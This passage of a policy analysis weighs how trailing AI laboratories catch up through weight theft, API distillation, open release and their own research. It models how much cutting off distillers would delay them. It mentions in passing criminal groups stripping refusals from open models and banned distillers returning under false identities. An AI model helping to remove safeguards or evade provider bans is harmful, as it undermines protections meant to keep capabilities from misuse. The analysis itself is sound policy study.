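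Epoch compares three ways for a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' computing power to catch up: inventing its own methods, copying the leaders' methods and distilling their models. It thinks, on weak evidence, that distillation might reduce the computing power needed several-fold. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini did considerably worse on some benchmarks.

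Epoch finds distillation the most promising of the three but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. It argues that new methods don't help a follower catch up if the leaders can use them too, and the leaders read other laboratories' papers and hire their researchers. Research can still rank first for know-how, because a follower can learn a great deal from it and remain behind.

### How the ranking changes with the follower

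Followers have very different chances of success on each route. Commey gives every actor a separate rate for each route, in expected successes per year, and adds them:

*λ = λ(theft) + λ(distillation) + λ(open release) + λ(research)*

The average wait until the first route succeeds is 1/λ years, and the chance of success within a year is 1 − e^(−λ). In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 for a sophisticated adversary, which means an average wait of about 13 months and a 61% chance of success within a year. For ordinary defenders, such as people who maintain widely used software, λ is 0.70, which means about 17 months and 50%. If the developer published the weights immediately, everyone's chance would rise to 100%. That would be a gain of 50 percentage points for the defenders, 39 for the adversary and almost 100 for opportunistic attackers, whose λ is close to zero.

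Commey chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them for real followers. The model also assumes that a follower either has an adequate substitute or doesn't, which fits a copied file better than a partly successful student model. The model still explains why open release matters most to followers with few alternatives.

The next table ranks the routes by how useful they are to each follower and how likely they are to work. All the rankings are judgements.

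| Follower | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory with a strong base model | Independent research | API distillation | Open release | Weight theft |
| State intelligence service | Weight theft | Open release | API distillation | Independent research |
| Small firm | Open release | API distillation | Independent research | Weight theft |
| Criminal group | Open release | Weight theft | API distillation | Independent research |

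**A large laboratory** gets the most from distillation because it can fill particular gaps in its own model and then continue with reinforcement learning. CNAS adds that China has relatively few companies selling expert-written data and training environments, so a laboratory may use Claude in place of a supplier it can't find at home. Research still comes first, because the teacher model's answers are much less useful without a good base model and training system. Open models help as teachers and as sources of design ideas, but the laboratory may already have a model just as good.

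Theft ranks last for the laboratory because it is difficult and legally risky. If a government stole the weights and passed them on, theft could rank first. By Epoch's argument, distillation would rank above research if the routes were ranked by how much they narrow the gap with richer rivals.

**A state intelligence service** with strong hacking teams would rank theft first. It can keep a stolen copy secret and use the complete model without training anything. It may also have a large budget. RAND cites at least $3.7 billion that the US Department of Defense allocated to cyber operations in 2020, and an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. A service without such teams would probably rank open release first.

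API distillation comes third for the intelligence service. The service would have to train a student model, accept a less capable model and send its questions through an American company's systems. It can benefit more easily when laboratories in its own country do the distilling. RAND warns that companies are much harder to protect where intelligence services have a history of using state power at home, so a service may be able to take a domestic laboratory's model even if the laboratory never publishes it.

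**A small firm** benefits most from open weights, as long as it chooses a model it can run. Commey notes that an actor who needs several things at once has to wait for the slowest one. For example, a firm could download K3 in an afternoon but wait indefinitely for the 64 chips Moonshot recommends.

Distillation through an API ranks second for the firm because it can produce a small, cheap model for one task, often legitimately. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models, and OpenRouter has a setting that limits requests to models whose authors allow distillation. A firm that only needs to use a capability can pay for the API without distilling anything. Independent research beyond small adaptations is usually too expensive, and theft would put the business at risk.

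**A criminal group** also does best with open weights, which it can use unmonitored and modify to remove refusals. API distillation ranks third because the provider's safeguards are strictest on the subjects the group is most likely to want, and the group would still have to train a student model. A stolen access key would be quicker for ordinary tasks, but it works only until the provider cancels it.

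Weight theft ranks narrowly ahead of distillation for criminals because one success would give them the whole model. The order could easily be reversed, since few groups could break into a frontier developer and fewer could run the model they stole. A group that stole a model might prefer to demand a ransom for it. Independent research ranks last for both criminals and intelligence services, because neither usually has a reason to build a frontier laboratory to get a capability that already exists elsewhere.

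### How the routes feed one another

Commey's calculation treats the routes as independent, but success on one often makes another easier. Stolen or open weights, for example, can serve as a teacher for distillation. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil because developers can modify and experiment with them. As open models improve, a laboratory has less need to use Claude or GPT as a teacher.

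*America’s Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes the same dependence among Western start-ups, which use each new Qwen, Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek model as a starting point, a teacher and a source of synthetic data. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best models, products built on them would gradually fall behind. Sequoia invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in their supply of models, but this use of open weights is consistent with what Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5.

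Weights can also help with research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights may reveal some of the methods a developer used to create or improve the model, so a skilled laboratory could learn something from them that it would not learn from an API.

Capability gained through distillation can also spread through open release to people who never sent the original provider a request. Wildeford and Bearman cite an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, which found Russian military developers adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese open models for use in Ukraine. The developers run them on machines with no outside connection. Any ability that Qwen gained from Claude passes to these users with the rest of the model, though nobody knows how much of Qwen's ability came from Claude.

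Copying a model's weights loses none of its ability, but each round of distillation usually loses some. Publishing a distilled model therefore spreads its capability more faithfully than having every follower distil it again. For example, R1's 32-billion-parameter student kept 87% of its teacher's science score. If a second student were distilled from the first and lost the same proportion, it would have 76% of the original score. This is a rough illustration, because better data and reinforcement learning could recover some of the loss.

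Distillation can help espionage too. CNAS cites a congressional committee's finding that some resellers of American models send their traffic over networks run by China Telecom and China Unicom. Chinese law requires both companies to cooperate with the security services, which could therefore obtain users' questions and the models' answers. CNAS also expects stronger Chinese models to make state hacking faster and harder to detect. Its main concern is attacks on infrastructure and telecommunications, but the same skills could help an intruder steal weights from an AI developer.

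Finally, one open release can encourage another. Wildeford and Bearman say that several AI companies decide whether to publish a model by asking how much risk it would add beyond what is already available. A capable Chinese model with weak safeguards raises that baseline, so an American company can more easily justify publishing a riskier model of its own. On OpenAI's biology test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. On that result alone, a company using this reasoning could have concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk.

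## Whether closing the API route matters while the others stay open

Closing the API route delays a follower only if no other route would have provided the same capability just as soon. The length of the delay therefore depends on theft, open release and the follower's own research as much as on distillation.

### A simple model of the lag

Suppose a follower wants a capability that has just appeared at the frontier and takes it from whichever route delivers first. Let *T* be the number of months until it can steal the weights, *O* the months until somebody publishes an equally capable open model, and *R* the months its own research would take without distillation. If distillation saves *s* months of that research, the lag is the smallest of three times:

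*lag = min(T, O, R − s)*

If providers shut distillers out completely, *s* falls to zero. *O* may rise, because the laboratory that publishes the open model may also have been distilling.

The table uses illustrative figures, not estimates, of 10 months for a laboratory's own research and 4 months for the saving from distillation. A "dependent" open release comes from a laboratory that also distils and loses 4 months when it has to stop.

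| Case | Lag with distillation | Lag after closure | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent open release at 7 months, no theft | min(7, 6) = 6 | min(11, 10) = 10 | 4 months |
| Independent open release at 7 months, no theft | min(7, 6) = 6 | min(7, 10) = 7 | 1 month |
| Theft at 2 months | min(2, 7, 6) = 2 | min(2, 7, 10) = 2 | None |

The result depends heavily on how much the open laboratory relies on distillation. If closure delayed that laboratory by only one month, its model would arrive at 8 months and the follower would download it, so closure would set the follower back two months instead of four. Nobody has measured this reliance for any real laboratory.

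The market in late 2026 looks most like the dependent case. Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of the strongest open models, and Anthropic accuses all four of distilling Claude. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese ones, so even some American open models have a link to the same source. But OpenAI could publish another model like gpt-oss without distilling anyone else's, which would limit what closing the API route could achieve.

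Theft is different because it usually helps only the thief. If an intelligence service steals a model after two months and keeps it secret, closing the API route doesn't slow that service, but it can still delay every company and criminal group without a copy.

Observed lags fit the model loosely. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps between 4 and 14 months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches careers and AI risk, reports an estimate that China's shortage of computing power alone would put it 13 months behind. The article puts the actual lag at six and a half months and attributes the difference to distillation, citing an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation closes roughly half the gap. On those figures, *R* is 13 months and *s* is 6.5 months,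 and closing the API route would double the lag if no open release or theft intervened.

80,000 Hours compares the benefit to having four times as many chips, which appears to be the same estimate in different units. The United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, or four doublings. If each doubling accounts for an equal share of the 13-month gap, or 3.25 months, then closing half the gap is equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips.

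The weak step is crediting distillation with the whole difference, because Chinese laboratories also read published research, hire experienced people and design efficient models. If distillation accounted for only a quarter of the 6.5-month difference, closing the API route would lengthen the lag from 6.5 months to about 8.

### What the model leaves out

In practice, defences block only some distillation. If they remove a share *c* of its benefit, the follower's own research takes *R − (1 − c)s* months, which is 8 months in the example when half the benefit is removed. With a dependent open release, the lag then rises from 6 months to 8, half the increase that complete closure would achieve. With an independent release, it rises to 7, the same as with complete closure, because the follower can download the open model then. Partial defences can therefore achieve all of the added delay when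 complete closure would add little, but only part of it when closure would add a lot.

Hiding a model's reasoning is one kind of partial closure. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested its effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on output from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the student scored about 3% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55% after training on a teacher's reasoning traces. On the harder MATH problems, the traces helped much less, with scores of 12 to 16%, compared with 11% for questions and answers alone. Summaries of the reasoning helped too, but less than full traces. The experiment is better evidence that summaries transfer some capability than of how much a large laboratory gets from them, because a tiny model that starts near zero has much more to gain than Kimi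 or GLM does.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, which would make those answers less valuable as training data. They say Chinese companies already run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so altered answers may work best against less careful distillers.

A single figure for the lag also hides differences between skills and between releases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects defences against distillation to have an effect sooner than curbs on computing, because they interfere with the post-training behind intermediate releases. A shortage of computing power affects flagship models more, because they need large pre-training runs. Distillation could therefore save several months on an update that improves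 coding, but almost no time on the base model for the next flagship.

Finally, followers combine routes. A laboratory that loses Claude as a teacher can distil an open model, and if this recovered one of the four months, its own research would take nine months after closure. Theft may also fail, and its timing is uncertain. A 25% chance of theft at two months would reduce the expected gain in the dependent case from four months to three.

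### The argument from chip controls

American supporters of closing the API route mostly argue that distillation erodes the lead that chip controls protect. CNAS explains that when a Chinese laboratory has an American model write its training data, the computation runs on American chips, which leaves the laboratory's own chips free for other uses. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says democracies can establish a commanding lead if policymakers tighten controls on computing power, disrupt distillation and speed up the adoption of AI. If policymakers don't build on the existing lead, Anthropic expects China to be competitive near the frontier.

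Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%.

Distillation can't cancel out the effect of chip controls. CNAS notes that a developer needs computing power to train on distilled data and then to serve the finished model, so a chip shortage limits how useful distillation is. Anthropic's two scenarios differ in several policies at once, so they don't show how much of the lead depends on stopping distillation.

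The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a few months since early 2025. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, the America First Policy Institute argues that a regular cycle of distilling an American model and releasing a Chinese one explains this steady lag better than independent innovation does. It concludes that without distillation, America's lead might be far larger than seven months. But a stable ratio of computing power would also produce a stable lag, as Epoch AI suggested, and so would a shared habit of releasing a major model every six months or so.

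SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, found a less stable pattern. On a set of benchmarks, open models took half as long with each generation to catch up with the first closed model of that generation. This is a different measurement from Epoch's average gap, so both can be right. If the trend continued without help from distillation, closing the API route would become less and less useful. In the example, an independent open release at 6 months instead of 7 would reduce the gain to zero. But SemiAnalysis counts distillation among the reasons secrets don't last, so closing the API route might slow the trend.

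Supporters also disagree about whether providers' own defences are enough. Just Security calls them triage, because a distiller that loses an account suffers no other penalty. It proposes first putting the laboratories on the Entity List, but concedes a weakness in this step, citing findings by the risk intelligence company Kharon that Chinese companies on the list have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. The next step would be to bar American cloud companies from selling the laboratories computing power for training and to sanction the people and resellers involved. The laboratories' assets would be frozen only if they carried on. CNAS would start with sanctions on resellers and a ban on providing AI services to the developers.

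### Doubts about a ban and alternatives to it

Lambert doubts that closing the API route would set Chinese laboratories back much, or that the United States could enforce the closure. He expects Chinese companies to keep abusing APIs even if the United States penalises them, and compares them with the developers of Chinese multimedia models, who have taken risks with copyrighted material that no American company would. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, adds that a ban on distillation itself is technically unenforceable, because any customer with access to a model's answers can turn them into training data.

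*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a frontier model's output is an excellent starting point for teaching a model to reason, especially early in mid-training. But it strongly disputes that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to American models. Fedasiuk also thinks that stopping the campaigns would only "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He cites DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating AI agents as the companies' own research.

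Supporters of closure can accept much of this, since they want to slow China down. A rule that distillers often break can still make data scarcer and more expensive, and the late arrival of GLM-5.5 is weak evidence that defences can do so. Lambert does not defend the false accounts either. He wants American companies to be able to sell API access without giving away what they meant to keep hidden, but he objects to policies that treat all training on a model's answers as an attack.

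Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, would likewise target illegitimate access instead of distillation. He argues that intellectual property law fits distillation badly:

- Copyright protects human authorship, which a model's answers generally lack.
- Patents cover particular inventions, and distillation does not by itself copy a patented method.
- Trade secret law requires a company to keep the information secret, but any customer can get ordinary answers.

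The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised computer access, is more promising when a banned distiller returns under a false identity, although breaking a provider's terms is generally not enough to violate it. Sokhansanj also worries that a property right in a model's answers would be unfair, because frontier developers trained their models on other people's writing and could then stop others from learning from those models.

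Two disclosures from September make Sokhansanj's proposal look less complete than it did in July. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, so a rule about how companies gain API access might not cover it. Sokhansanj also said the trade secret case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, and Anthropic now says that Moonshot and DeepSeek did. If that is true, some distillation might count as theft by his own reasoning.

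The Straits Times reported that Chinese officials call distillation standard practice, and Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique. Neither description addresses the complaint about false accounts. The officials also say they are open to acting against intellectual property theft, but this commits Beijing to very little if Sokhansanj is right that most distillation is not intellectual property theft.

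Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy, because the developers trained their own models on text scraped from the internet. Just Security replies that copyright holders can sue those developers in American courts, and that Washington's interest is in what reaches the Chinese military, regardless of which side behaved better commercially.

The technology editor of Semafor would put the effort into defence, because governments can't stop software at borders. This argument is most persuasive when an independent open release is coming soon, because closing the API route then gains perhaps a month, while a repaired security flaw stays repaired whoever has the model. But better-defended networks don't stop a foreign army from using a model for surveillance, or a rival company from using it to win customers. Organisations also need time to strengthen their defences, which closure might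 give them.

### What a few months are worth

Cyber defenders have the clearest use for a delay. 80,000 Hours expects China to have a model as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos within months of the original, and the harm Mythos could do becomes much harder to prevent once others have an equivalent. If closing the API route lengthens China's lag from 6 months to 10, defenders have two-thirds more time to find and fix flaws with the help of American models. They benefit only if they can access those models and have the staff to install the fixes. Closing the route protects them from criminals only if it delays the next strong open release, since most criminal groups would get their model from one.

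A delay could also hold back the Chinese military. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and concludes that the main benefit of distillation is gaining step-by-step reasoning, the most expensive capability to build. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Closing the API route would postpone improvements to such systems, but the military would keep the models it already has. If installing and testing a new system takes a year, a one-month delay in the underlying model makes little difference.

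CNAS is more concerned about AI systems speeding up AI research, and mentions MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If progress accelerates, a lead of the same number of months means a larger gap in capability, so each month matters more.

In the model, closing the API route delays the follower by four months at every later capability level, and this delay doesn't grow over time. CNAS expects the benefits of distillation to compound, because each generation's gains become the base for the next. In that case *s* would grow and closure would matter more. Lambert expects *s* to shrink as laboratories rely more on reinforcement learning. Whether *s* grows or shrinks matters more for long-term policy than the size of the saving in 2026.

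The value of the lead also depends on what the leader does with it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that every month therefore counted. 80,000 Hours instead infers from China's reliance on American chips and models that the United States may have more room to slow down for safety than talk of a race suggests. Four extra months would reduce the risk from a dangerous model if developers spent them testing it, but the world might be no safer if they spent that time building a more dangerous one, even though China would be further behind.

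### What the delay costs others

Closing the API route would make customers wait longer for cheaper models. Kimi K3 costs $35 less per million output tokens than Claude Fable, so a business that uses a billion a month could save up to $35,000 a month by switching, if K3 is good enough for its work. If closure had delayed K3 by four months, that business would have paid up to $140,000 more, and the extra money would have gone to the companies that most want closure. The actual amount would be lower, because K3 uses more tokens for the same work and the business might have chosen a cheaper closed model than Fable.

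If American frontier capability reaches Western developers of open models mainly through Chinese laboratories that distilled it, closing the API to those laboratories would cut off the Western developers too. Sequoia Capital points out that these developers may legally learn from a Chinese open model, but that GPT's and Claude's terms forbid them from using those models' outputs in the same way. Sequoia says they lack a direct route from American frontier models.

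OpenAI and Anthropic could open that route by allowing selected developers to train on their outputs, but this would partly defeat the purpose of closure. Once a Western developer published the resulting model, Chinese laboratories could download and distil it like anyone else. Supporters of closure must choose between helping open developers at home and keeping capability from followers abroad, unless the selected developers agree not to publish their weights.

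Altered answers would create a worse problem for researchers than bans do. A researcher whose account Anthropic closes by mistake knows about it and can appeal. But if an honest experiment looks suspicious because it involves thousands of similar questions, the researcher might receive subtly degraded answers and publish false results about the model. Following the security agencies' recommendation would therefore require a very low rate of false alarms, which outsiders would have trouble checking.

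Some feared costs had not appeared by the autumn. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, wrote in mid-October that the United States was relying on technical defences, bans on government procurement and support for American open models instead of a general ban. Sanctions could still impose other costs, because China could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals. Just Security warns that the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths and little protection against a long interruption in supply. A dispute about distillation could therefore raise costs for companies that have nothing to do with AI.

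### Where followers would turn instead

Chinese companies have responded to each American restriction on chips with a workaround. Just Security lists stockpiling, smuggling, using front companies and renting computing power abroad, and describes distillation as another such adaptation. A company that loses one source will probably look first for the most similar one. Moonshot's reported move to Google's and Meta's models fits this pattern, since switching to another API requires much less change than starting a research programme or stealing model weights.

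Closing the API route would make theft more attractive, at least in theory. Suppose a country's laboratories could reach a frontier model's capability in six months through distillation or ten through their own research, and its intelligence service could steal the model after eight. While distillation is possible, theft saves the laboratories no time. After closure, theft saves them two months, so closure delays them by two months instead of four. Better protection for APIs therefore makes protecting weights more important.

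There is evidence that Chinese hackers want American AI secrets, but none that the distillation defences drove them to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* cites Google research from September 2026 that found Chinese actors targeting proprietary AI research and models at government, military, healthcare and media organisations as well as AI companies. It also reports that a group called TA419 has tried to steal the passwords of American AI policy specialists since at least April 2025, long before the 2026 defences. A shift to theft would show up as a rise in attempts to steal model weights after providers tightened their APIs, but no public count of such attempts exists. The incentive to steal a frontier model was already strong, so closing the API route may add little to it.

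A shift towards independent research could hurt the United States more in the long run. Lambert relays the investor Kevin Xu's argument that Chinese companies which rely on distillation to stay close to the frontier will never learn the techniques they need to overtake it. Cutting them off would give American companies a short-term lead but might force their rivals to become better researchers. In the model, closing the API route would then gradually reduce *R*. If better methods cut a laboratory's own research time from 10 months to 8, half of the four-month gain would disappear, and at 6 months all of it would.

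Some people in China worry about dependence for the same reason. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who trained a model on o1's answers warned that excessive distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University as saying that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". ByteDance's reported ban on distilling other companies' models suggests that at least one large company has acted on this concern. But the leading Chinese laboratories already do a lot of original research, and they had strong commercial reasons to improve it before anyone restricted distillation. Xu's argument is right only if they were holding back on that research, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's work on R1.

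Independent research also needs chips for experiments, and the November rule makes these harder to rent abroad. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its Ascend processors. He called 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks China's industry may become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If Huawei's systems prove reliable, labs that lose access to Claude will have a better chance of replacing it with their own work.
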